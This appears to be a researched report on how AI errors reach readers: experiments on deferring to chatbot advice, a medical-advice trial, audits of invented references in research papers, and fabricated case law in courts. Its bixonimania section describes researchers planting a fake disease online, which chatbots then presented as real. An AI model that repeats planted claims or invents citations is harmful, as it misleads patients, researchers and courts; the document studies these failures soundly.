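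Financial incentives made people ask for advice less often. In the experiment with reminders, they consulted the model on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Incentives also raised accuracy among people with AI in all three experiments, although the advice itself had not changed. Yet at most 8% of their responses were "I don't know", far below the rate for people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of incentives on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but found no evidence of this. The effect was modest with or without AI.

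The conditions in the last two rows are closest to an AI Overview, which appears whether or not the reader asks for it. The results were much the same as when people had to ask, so people apparently stop saying "I don't know" even when they didn't choose to consult an AI system.

### Medical questions, where people also ignored good advice

A trial of medical advice suggests that readers do not always believe what they see. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written descriptions of a patient's symptoms and history. Participants had to choose the right level of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a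 search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website.

When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The fourth group chose the level of care about as well as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

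The conversations suggest two main reasons. Users often left out information, and they failed to use what the models told them. Excessive trust was not one of the main reasons. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, and only seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later. The models named a relevant condition in roughly 66% to 73% of conversations, but in at least about half of those, the user's final answer included none. The models suggested an average of just over two possible conditions per conversation, and about a third of these were correct. The users' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 39%.

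Some of the advice was wrong in ways users could not easily have spotted. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed on the surface of the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Newer models would probably do better alone than those in the 2024 trial, but their users might not, because the trial models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. General distrust of AI would not have solved the problem, since participants were already discarding correct suggestions.

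### Is it irrational to trust the answer?

One could object that none of this is a failure, because people are right to defer to a system that is usually right. Shaw and Nave themselves write that deference is "not inherently irrational". AI answers can also be a good way to learn. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) found that people learned as much about politics from chatbots as from their own searches.

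The puzzle experiments support the objection more than their headline figures suggest. In the first experiment, the chatbot was wrong about half the time, but people with access to it still got about 51% of the puzzles right, compared with 46% for people working alone. If people behaved the same way regardless of the chatbot's reliability, access would improve their accuracy as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. Most current systems are right far more often than that on ordinary questions.

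The results were less favourable in the third experiment, where people received money and feedback. They were right 63.3% of the time with the chatbot and 64.2% of the time on the puzzle without it, so the chatbot did not improve their accuracy on average. They had learned something about its errors but still followed more than half of its wrong advice.

It can be sensible to trust advice that turns out to be wrong, if one has reason to believe it. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their film questions rule out sensible deference because the advice was nearly always wrong, but participants did not know that, and those who had mostly had good answers from AI systems had some reason to trust this one. When the researchers tried several leading models on the same questions, the models were frequently right on all but the hardest.

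The confidence ratings show that participants with AI and money at stake badly misjudged how likely they were to be right, but acted reasonably on that judgment. They could win or lose ten cents per answer, so answering made sense if their chance of being right was above 50%. The same calculation determines when a model should guess. Their average confidence was 74, so by their own estimate they were right to answer. But they got 17% of the questions right, which works out to a loss of about 6 cents per question under the payment rule, compared with about 1 cent for people without AI.

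Skipping a check can also make sense for the reader but harm someone else. Suppose checking the eviction record would cost the letting agent £5 in time, the summary has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a check would catch the error 80% of the time. If the agent would lose £50 by acting on a false summary, checking is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × £50, or £2, to the agent, who sensibly skips it. But if the rejected applicant would also lose £2,000, the same check is worth £82 to the two of them together. These numbers are invented, but any reader who loses little from an error has little reason to look for it.

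### How far puzzles and trivia resemble everyday reading

Shaw told PsyPost that the puzzle experiments were "a clean demonstration" of the effect, not a full account of how people use AI. Everyday reading differs from the experiments in several ways, some of which probably make the effect stronger and others weaker.

Readers can check the answer to a puzzle using only the puzzle itself, as when they add up the prices and see that the ball does not cost ten cents. Checking whether a court dismissed an eviction suit in 2021 requires outside information. People might therefore reject even fewer false statements of fact than false solutions to puzzles, unless they know the subject. Many everyday readers do know something about the subject, particularly at work, whereas the film questions were deliberately obscure.

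Errors were also far more common in the experiments than in most everyday use. About half the chatbot's answers to the puzzles were wrong, as were nearly all the answers about films, compared with roughly one in eleven AI Overviews in Oumi's test. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct. Readers who saw fewer errors would have fewer chances to be misled, but they would also be reminded less often to be careful, so they might accept a larger share of the errors that remain.

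The stakes were a few cents per question, and most participants were paid volunteers with little reason to care about the answer. Someone with chest pain or a court deadline has much more reason to check. Many respondents to the Reuters Institute's survey said they took more care over health and politics, but the medical trial suggests that effort alone would not be enough for people who don't know which symptoms to mention.

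None of these experiments directly measured how often readers checked answers. Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked elsewhere. The experiments show how much readers rely on an answer when they have only that answer and their own judgement. In ordinary use, AI answers often come with links, and sometimes with warnings or signs of uncertainty that may prompt readers to check.

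The planted errors were also short, complete answers. In everyday text, the false part may be a single clause in an otherwise correct page, like the eviction in the letting agent's summary. Every participant who saw AI advice could tell that it came from a machine. The landlord who receives the agent's email did not ask a chatbot anything and may not know that one was involved. These experiments did not test readers in that position.

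## How do invented references get into research papers?

Readers like the landlord, who receive AI text without knowing it, are hard to study because it is difficult to tell which sentences in a document came from a model, or to check thousands of them for truth. References are easier to check. Judging a scientific claim may take an expert, but public databases list most of the cited papers that exist. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, call citations "a more auditable surface" for this reason. Several people also get a chance to catch a fabricated reference, since authors should have read what they cite, and moderators, reviewers or editors look at most papers before the public does.

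Studies use different tests for whether a reference exists. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, describes a reference that gave the title and venue of a real paper but credited it to prominent scholars who had not written it. Russinovich and colleagues count a badly wrong author list as a hallucination, while some other studies check only the title.

Research papers also cited missing works before ChatGPT existed. *GhostCite* (2026) describes a computer security paper from 2022 that cites "Heimdallr", supposedly presented at a conference in July 2021. The conference proceedings contain no such paper. ChatGPT cannot have invented it, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022. Counts of missing works can therefore overstate the number of AI hallucinations.

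### Counting the excess

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoided this problem by measuring change over time. They collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers that appeared in four archives between 2020 and 2025. Three hold preprints, which authors post before peer review: arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds peer-reviewed biomedical articles, and the researchers sampled a random tenth of its recent papers.

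A program looked up each title in an index built from two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for small differences in wording, and found 95.1% of the references. The researchers checked the failures by hand and found that most were either not academic works or titles that the software had extracted wrongly. They therefore had a language model remove entries that did not look academic, which left 2.33% unmatched. A second attempt at extracting the titles reduced this to 1.54%. Finally, they searched Google Scholar, which covers more than the two catalogues.

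The share of references that still had no match was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues treat the stable level as ordinary error, such as garbled formatting and real works that no database lists. They treat the rise above it as hallucination:

estimated share invented = share unmatched now − share unmatched before 2023

As a hypothetical example, if 0.5% of references were unmatched in 2021 and 0.9% in August 2025, the estimated share of invented references in August 2025 would be 0.4%. The study does this subtraction with a regression. The method gives a total but doesn't identify which references are invented, much as statisticians count excess deaths in a heatwave without knowing which people the heat killed.

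| Archive | Share of references invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month | Rise in papers with up to 10% of references unmatched | Rise in papers with at least 50% unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 | 3.6 points | 0.10 points |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 | 1.5 points | 0.17 points |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 | 7.4 points | 2.0 points |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 | 1.4 points | 0.02 points |

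Zhao and colleagues estimate that the four archives took in 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year. PubMed Central, whose articles have been through peer review, accounts for almost two-thirds of the August figure because it is so large.

The last two columns are evidence against the idea that a few careless or dishonest authors produced most of these references. Papers with a small proportion of unmatched references became much more common, while papers in which at least half were unmatched hardly did, except on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models output a mixture of real and invented papers, and that authors adopt some without looking each one up. Readers therefore can't avoid the problem by avoiding papers that look bad, since most references in the typical affected paper are sound.

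The subtraction works only if ordinary errors stayed at their old level. If authors had started to cite more obscure or very recent works, the unmatched share would have risen even without AI. Some evidence suggests that AI was responsible. The arXiv subfields with more signs of AI writing in their abstracts also had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. But authors who write with AI may also differ from others in other ways, such as how carefully they manage their references.

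Other features of the method push the estimate down. It accepts a reference that gives a real title with the wrong authors, like the one in computing education. It also accepts a title that several papers cite in Google Scholar, even if Google Scholar has no record of the work itself, so an invented reference would pass as real if enough authors had copied it. Zhao and colleagues think their total is very likely too low. That seems right if the baseline held, but no one can fully check whether it did.

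### What moderators and reviewers let through

arXiv's moderators screen submissions, though they do not systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025 an estimated 2.2% of the references in rejected papers were invented, several times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators were probably reacting to other faults in the same papers. This gave only slight protection, since 78.8% of the non-existent references still got through. arXiv now threatens authors who submit unchecked AI output, including invented sources, with a one-year ban, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*.

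Peer review did not do much better. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. Some unmatched references are real works missing from the databases, and reviewers would be right to leave them in. If the 85.3% includes any of these, it overstates how many invented references survive review.

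Invented references were least common in the best journals and most common in the worst, but a journal's standing made no clear difference among the many in between. Prestigious conferences have the problem too. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examined 100 invented references in papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Two of the references gave the author's name as "Firstname Lastname", which suggests that reviewers were not reading reference lists. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that final checks at another AI conference, ACL 2026, found references to non-existent literature in more than 100 accepted papers.

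The absolute number of invented references can be small. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed three hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of the main computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. Its researchers counted only cases they could prove by hand.

### The Lancet audit

Maxim Topaz, who studies AI in health care at Columbia University, became interested in fabricated references after nearly publishing one. He had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and, knowing that models hallucinate, had checked the references. A journal editor still questioned one. The chatbot had added a reference to a paper that did not exist, he told 林 (2026) in an interview in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*.

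In May 2026 Topaz and colleagues published an audit in *The Lancet* of 2.5 million open-access PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026. For each reference with an identifier, a program fetched the identifier's record and compared it with the citation in the paper. If the two did not match, and filters could not attribute the mismatch to something like an abbreviated title, the program searched for the cited title in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. If the title was found in any of them, the reference counted as a real paper with the wrong identifier; otherwise it counted as fabricated.

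The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. Of these papers, 2,564 had only one or two. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in January and most of February 2026. The system's precision was 91%, so about 9% of the references it flagged were probably not fabricated, but an error of that size cannot produce a tenfold rise.

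Some cases look worse than carelessness. In a 2025 paper on a type of bladder surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the program could check were invented, each on the paper's narrow topic and credited to real urologists. In another case, two people were core authors on 11 papers that one surgical journal published in a single year. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total, on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria. Topaz and colleagues see signs of paper mills, businesses that sell manuscripts to researchers who need publications. A paper mill may well use a chatbot, but its customers are not innocent users misled by a model. Badalova and Mayr point out that neither audit establishes what caused any particular fabricated reference.

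Both audits found that invented references rose most steeply in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay to publishing, because a biomedical paper typically takes 100 to 200 days from submission to print. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the same delay appears on arXiv, where authors post papers without waiting for a journal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise came when chatbots gained web search and "research agents", which write long reports with sources.

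*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that web search only partly prevents invented links. Eight models with web search invented 4.8% of the links they gave, and two research agents invented 10.7%. Google's agent gave 113 links per question and invented 13.3% of them, or about 15 per report. OpenAI's gave 41 and invented 3.5%, or one or two. These links were web addresses, not references to papers, but they show that a tool that cites more can also invent more.

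### Why the two counts differ

Audits of PubMed Central have produced very different rates of fabricated references. In the Lancet audit, which covered three years, Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 among 97.1 million references, or one in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues estimated the rate at 0.27%, or one in 370, and their estimate of the number for August 2025 alone is twice the Lancet audit's total.

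Timing explains part of the gap, because the Lancet figure is an average that includes 2023, when fabricated references were rare. At the end of 2025, the audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. With about 39 checkable references per paper, that is roughly one in 7,700 references, still a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' rate.

The rest probably comes mainly from which references each study could examine. The Lancet audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each paper it lists. HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* reports that this excluded 23% of the 125.6 million references. A paper that does not exist has no PubMed record, so a reference to it would normally have no identifier. The audit could catch it only if a person or software had attached another paper's number to it. Zhao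 and colleagues searched by title, so they needed no identifier.

A rough calculation shows that this explanation is possible. If nearly all the invented references were among the 23% without an identifier, about 1.2% of that group would have to be invented to produce an overall rate of 0.27%. That rate is plausible for a group that excludes most of the easily traceable literature. Topaz and colleagues could test the explanation by running their title search on a sample of the references they left out.

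Some of the difference may also arise because Zhao and colleagues' excess of unmatched references could include real but obscure works, whereas each of the Lancet audit's 4,046 hits went through several filters and a title search. Practical Neurology notes that the audit measured how many of its hits were false, but not how many fabricated references it missed. The audit's figure of one paper in 277 is best read as a minimum. In each archive that Zhao and colleagues studied, the share of papers with at least one unmatched reference rose by at least 2 percentage points, or one paper in 50.

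### Where the inventions come from

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for papers on 101 topics in four fields and collected 69,557 references. Naser told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight, which would push a model to guess when it could recall fewer. None of the models had web search, and most were the smaller ones in their families, so the results are weak evidence about the best current systems.

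Naser reports that between 11.4% and 56.8% of references were hallucinated, depending on the model. These figures are too high. Naser scored each reference out of 100 for how closely it matched a database record, and counted everything below 80 as hallucinated. But when another AI model looked up 75 references with scores from 65 to 79, 71 turned out to be real. Counting all references in that band as real lowers the range to between 9.3% and 23.8%, and the average across all references from about 42% to about 17%.

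About three-quarters of the remaining references were recognisable corruptions of a real paper's title, and about one in seven resembled nothing in the databases. The models seem to have stored some of a paper's details and filled in the rest with likely ones. This fits Kalai and colleagues' suggestion that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles.

Every model did worse when Naser asked for recent papers than when he asked for classics. Models also did much worse on structural engineering than on AI, which people discuss a lot online. Both results would fit with models guessing more about papers that appeared less often in their training text. Different models also tend to make different guesses. When only one of the ten models produced a title, it matched a real paper 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% when three or more did.

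In Naser's control test, the instructions were not to cite any papers, and none of the ten models cited any. The result shows only that the models followed the instructions, so it doesn't support Naser's further conclusion that models invent references only when someone asks for them.

Invented references are far more common in models' suggestions than in papers. If 17% of the references a model suggests are invented, unchecked suggestions would have to make up only about 1.6% of the references in PubMed Central to produce an invention rate of 0.27%. On SSRN, they would have to make up about 11%. Most authors evidently check what a model suggests or find their references in some other way.

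An author can also end up with invented references without asking a chatbot for sources. In July 2026 the journal PNAS retracted a commentary on the ageing brain, according to *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026). Its two authors had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn a list of PubMed identifiers into formatted references, and they did not check the results before submitting. Most of the article's dozen or more references could not be traced. Similarly, Topaz had only wanted help with his prose. People who know that chatbots invent papers may be careful when they ask for sources, but much less careful when they ask for tidier formatting.

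### A disease that does not exist

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text from the web ends up in a chatbot's answers. She invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she says she needed something "credible enough for a human eye that wouldn't care to look deeply into it".

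Her team published two blog posts and two preprints in the spring of 2024. Anyone who read the preprints would have seen that they were a joke. The lead author's name means "the Lying Loser", and his university and its city do not exist. The text includes the sentence "This entire paper is made up" and describes 50 made-up participants. The authors thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and acknowledge funding from the Sideshow Bob Foundation, named after a villain in *The Simpsons*.

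By April 2024, chatbots were presenting bixonimania, an invented disease, as real. Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Gemini attributed it to too much blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, which makes them less surprising, but others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström says that when she described symptoms, the chatbots first suggested ordinary explanations such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

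She describes the experiment as demonstrating how training data shapes a model. But a few weeks is very little time for new text to be used in training and reach a product, so at least some of the chatbots probably found her posts by searching the web. If so, the weakness was in how they evaluated a source they had just retrieved.

In November 2024 the disease appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients in India with periorbital melanosis (POM), or dark skin around the eyes. They found that patients with more severe darkening spent more time looking at screens. In discussing this finding, they wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited one of the joke preprints. The sentence comes between two unremarkable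 ones about eye strain and eye rubbing, and it agrees with the study's own finding, so a reviewer would have had little reason to question it.

The journal, *Cureus*, retracted the article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. The notice (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026, in *Retraction*) gives the reason as three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease", and says the editors no longer have confidence in the work. The authors disagree with the decision. The preprint server has also taken down both preprints.

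There is little evidence that AI contributed to the journal article, although the case is famous as an AI failure. The retraction notice does not mention AI, and the authors could have found the preprint through an ordinary search. Whoever added the reference had probably cited the preprint without reading it, something researchers have long done. Unlike a fabricated reference, the bixonimania preprint existed, so a program that checks whether cited works exist would not have flagged it. The chatbots were repeating a falsehood that the researchers had planted on purpose, not hallucinating one.

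The experiment shows that a handful of posts can be enough to get a false condition into chatbots' medical answers. Osmanovic Thunström also says the chatbots treated bixonimania as more credible after a journal had mentioned it. She gives no measurements, but her claim is plausible because both people and search tools give weight to peer-reviewed journals.

### Who is harmed

The surest harm is to readers, who may be reading AI text even if they have never used a chatbot. Some lose time looking for a fabricated reference, and the rest will think a claim has more support than it has. Topaz and colleagues go further and write that "the evidence they claim to support is fictional", but this is true only of claims with no other support. Most affected papers have one or two fabricated references in a long list, and neither audit tested whether any paper's conclusions depended on them.

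Unless automatic checks do it for them, reviewers and editors will have to check references, a task they could once mostly skip. Authors may face more serious consequences. 李 and 梅 report that in December 2025 a journal retracted a paper on Hong Kong's birth rate because AI had invented some of its references, and that the senior author gave up a post as associate dean. The university said it would also deal with the first author, a doctoral student, under its disciplinary procedures.

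Zhao and colleagues found that the names on invented references are often invented too. When they belong to real researchers, those researchers have 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than researchers named on comparable real references, and are somewhat more likely to have male names. An invented reference is of little use to the person it names and may embarrass them. The real papers that models recommend are a greater worry. In papers with invented references, the genuine references also favoured prominent authors, which would leave less credit for everyone else. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. Authors who know the field least may rely on famous names whether or not they use a chatbot.

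Fabricated references can also make later ones harder to detect. Google Scholar lists works that other papers cite, even when it has no copy of them, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries that match no real publication. A student who looks up a fabricated reference may therefore find it listed. Zhao and colleagues also expect later models to learn these references from the papers they train on. This is fairly likely, but they did not test it.

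Harm to patients is the most serious possibility and has the least evidence. Topaz told 林 that clinical guidelines rest on systematic reviews, which draw on other reviews, so an invented reference in a review could influence treatment. In the Lancet audit, review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. Reviews have longer reference lists, which may explain the difference.

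Neither audit traced a fabricated reference into a guideline, let alone to a patient. Teams that combine the results of clinical trials have some protection, because they need data from each trial and can't extract it from a paper that does not exist. The protection fails if a guideline's authors rely on a review's summary without opening its sources. Journals would also give them little warning. When Topaz and colleagues did their audit, 98.4% of the papers they had flagged had been neither corrected nor retracted.

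## What happens when invented cases reach a court?

Court filings get more hostile readers than journal articles do. When a lawyer cites an earlier case, the opposing lawyer can gain a lot by showing that the case does not exist, and can usually check in minutes because courts publish decisions under standard references. The judge and clerks also have reasons to check. If any of them finds an invented case, the judge often describes it in a public decision, so courts leave an unusually good record of AI errors.

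The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in Manhattan. Two lawyers filed a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up, and Judge P. Kevin Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", as Hicks recounts in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). One of the lawyers had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the $5,000 penalty was for more than the original mistake, because Castel found that the lawyers had deliberately avoided learning the truth and had made misleading statements to the court.

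### How many cases courts have found

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, began collecting such decisions in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a problem for courts. He had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). His list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, usually a fake citation. It also includes a few in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it. Many of the decisions imposed no penalty, and the list leaves out fakes that no court noticed.

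The database had 912 cases around late January 2026, so it grew about two and a half times in ten months. When Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October, the database held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them American. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). Cases involving US lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to the download. Some of the jump after 2024 probably reflects better record-keeping, since Charlotin started only in 2025. Britain has far fewer known cases. A tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

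Judges are more lenient with people who have no lawyer. An early-2026 copy of Charlotin's database lists 50 decisions dated 9 to 23 January. Of the 28 that involved people representing themselves, 16 ended with only a warning, compared with 4 of the 21 that involved lawyers in private or civil practice. The remaining decision involved a prosecutor.

The number of new cases per quarter is probably falling, but by less than the current figures suggest. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. The recent figures are incomplete because Charlotin often learns of a decision weeks after a judge issues it. He added 150 cases between Vaquill's download and Robert's article, and at most 117 of those can date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 came from earlier quarters. The third quarter would need another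 59 cases to match the second.

Meanwhile, people are using AI for more legal work. Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, filed this year in two Californian counties, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. If AI-assisted filings are increasing while fake cases become rarer, the error rate per filing must be falling quite fast, unless judges have stopped remarking on the fakes. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. "I don’t think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert.

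### Whether legal research tools have improved

Legal research companies have built AI tools that search a library of real cases and then write an answer from what they find, which ought to prevent inventions. Magesh and colleagues tested several of these tools in 2024 and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, a result that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still cites. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it, so many of the failures involved real cases. The figures are a poor guide to current products, because the companies have had more than two years to improve them.

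The newer study *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), measured how often OpenAI's general-purpose models invent legal citations. Early versions of GPT-4o did much better than GPT-3.5, but the rate rose again, to 6.57%, with GPT-5.1. If that is the chance that any one citation is invented, and the errors are independent, a brief with 15 citations has about a 64% chance of containing at least one invented citation. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

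This seems to contradict Charlotin's explanation for the decline, but both accounts could be right. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025, and OpenAI has replaced it several times since. A lawyer can also now connect a chatbot to a database of real cases, as Hicks describes.

Specialised tools have not solved the problem either. In *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeal decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a product of the legal publisher Westlaw. In January a judge declined to punish a lawyer whose filing cited a non-existent Wisconsin case. The judge attributed the error to reliance on another commercial service, Bloomberg Law, and found it inadvertent rather than reckless or in bad faith. Vaquill found that a tool sold to lawyers was identified in 30 to 40 of the 587 US lawyer cases, and ChatGPT or another GPT model in about 57. In most of the rest, nobody had identified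 the tool.

Some of the remaining errors are harder for a court to catch. Hicks describes a test by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, in which even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a later court had set aside. A program that looks up citations would not detect an unnecessary concession. The opponent, who helps catch fake cases, would have no reason to point out a concession that helps their own side. Fewer invented cases therefore doesn't mean that AI-written briefs serve clients better.

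### When nobody catches the fake in time

The legal journalist Joe Patrice, quoted in Karabin (2025), said that until the summer of 2025, lawyers and judges had generally caught invented cases before they did real harm. The exception was a divorce case in Georgia.

In October 2023 a woman petitioned to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband should not have been allowed to notify her of the suit by publishing a notice. The husband's lawyer cited fictitious cases in reply, and the trial court cited two of them in its order rejecting her petition, according to Freed (2025). The judge had apparently signed an order drafted by a lawyer in the case, a common practice in American state courts according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. A false sentence can therefore pass from one side's brief into a signed, binding order with very little rewriting.

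In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the lawyer cited more fake cases in the appeal, including some that supposedly entitled the husband to his legal fees. The Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order and sent the petition back for a new hearing (Watkins, 2025). It also fined the lawyer $2,500, the most its rules allowed, according to Legal AI Governance's *Shahid v. Esaam*.

In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew error-filled orders. Neals's opinion misquoted real cases and got some of their outcomes wrong. Wingate's order, which temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes, named organisations that were not parties to the suit. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published that October, Neals attributed the errors to an intern who had used ChatGPT, and Wingate to a clerk who had used Perplexity, another AI tool. Both judges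 said the drafts had gone out without their usual review. Lawyers do not see a judge's drafts, so they could object only after the orders had been issued.

An opponent may also be a weak check if both sides use the same sort of tool. Amir (2026), in *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario*, reports that a judge removed lawyers from a case after discovering that both sides had used AI to argue it.

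### An imaginary precedent in a decision to prosecute

Opposing lawyers also have to see a document before they can catch an invented case in it. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decides whether to prosecute most suspects in England. In February 2026, lawyers for a 14-year-old boy asked it to reconsider its decision to charge him with a serious sexual offence, allegedly committed when he was 11. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) gives the dates from the High Court's judgment. On 21 April, a senior Crown prosecutor decided to continue the prosecution. Her written record of her reasons referred three times to *R v J*, supposedly a 2024 Court of Appeal decision. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later.

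The CPS did not disclose the record to the boy's lawyers until 7 October. They then discovered that *R v J* did not exist. By 15 October the prosecutor had signed a witness statement calling the citation an error and saying she had meant a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The imaginary case had been in the file for more than five months, and a senior colleague had given approval without catching it, but the boy's lawyers found it within eight days of disclosure.

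The boy's lawyers argued that the principles in the record could not be found in the 2009 case either, and that they were wrong in law. On 29 October the judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the citation made no difference. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, quotes their reasoning that the question was whether any of the principles was wrong, whatever case the prosecutor had credited them to. The boy's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges had already rejected her criticisms of the others. The judges did not mention AI or explain where the citation came from, so their judgment does not establish that a model invented the case.

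The order in *Shahid* was set aside, while this decision stood, although both cited cases that did not exist. An invented case can be attached to a correct statement of the law, so a court that checks the statement independently may reach the same result without the case. This is reassuring only if someone does the checking. In the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a filing was "corrected" by deleting the fake cases and leaving the legal claims they had supported, which the judge called a cover-up.

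AI definitely played a part in an earlier CPS error. The service cited two hallucinated cases while opposing an extradition appeal, and a junior barrister then copied them into a second document. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that the judge who allowed the appeal to proceed had both fakes in the papers and did not notice them. The barrister later raised doubts internally, shortly before the other side did. The two cases were left out of the next written argument, but the court was not told why. The appeals failed for other reasons, and the judge said the fakes had not affected the outcome.

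### Who pays

Penalties on lawyers are the most visible harm, and most are modest. In Vaquill's count, 116 of the 587 US lawyer cases led to a professional sanction and 158 to a payment of more than a dollar, with a median of $3,000. The largest was $110,204, in *Couvrette*. A lawyer's response after the fake cases are found can matter as much as the fakes themselves. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had accepted responsibility. Other lawyers have tried to correct the problem and failed. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* describes a Nevada case in which the brief that replaced one with fake cases contained more fake cases.

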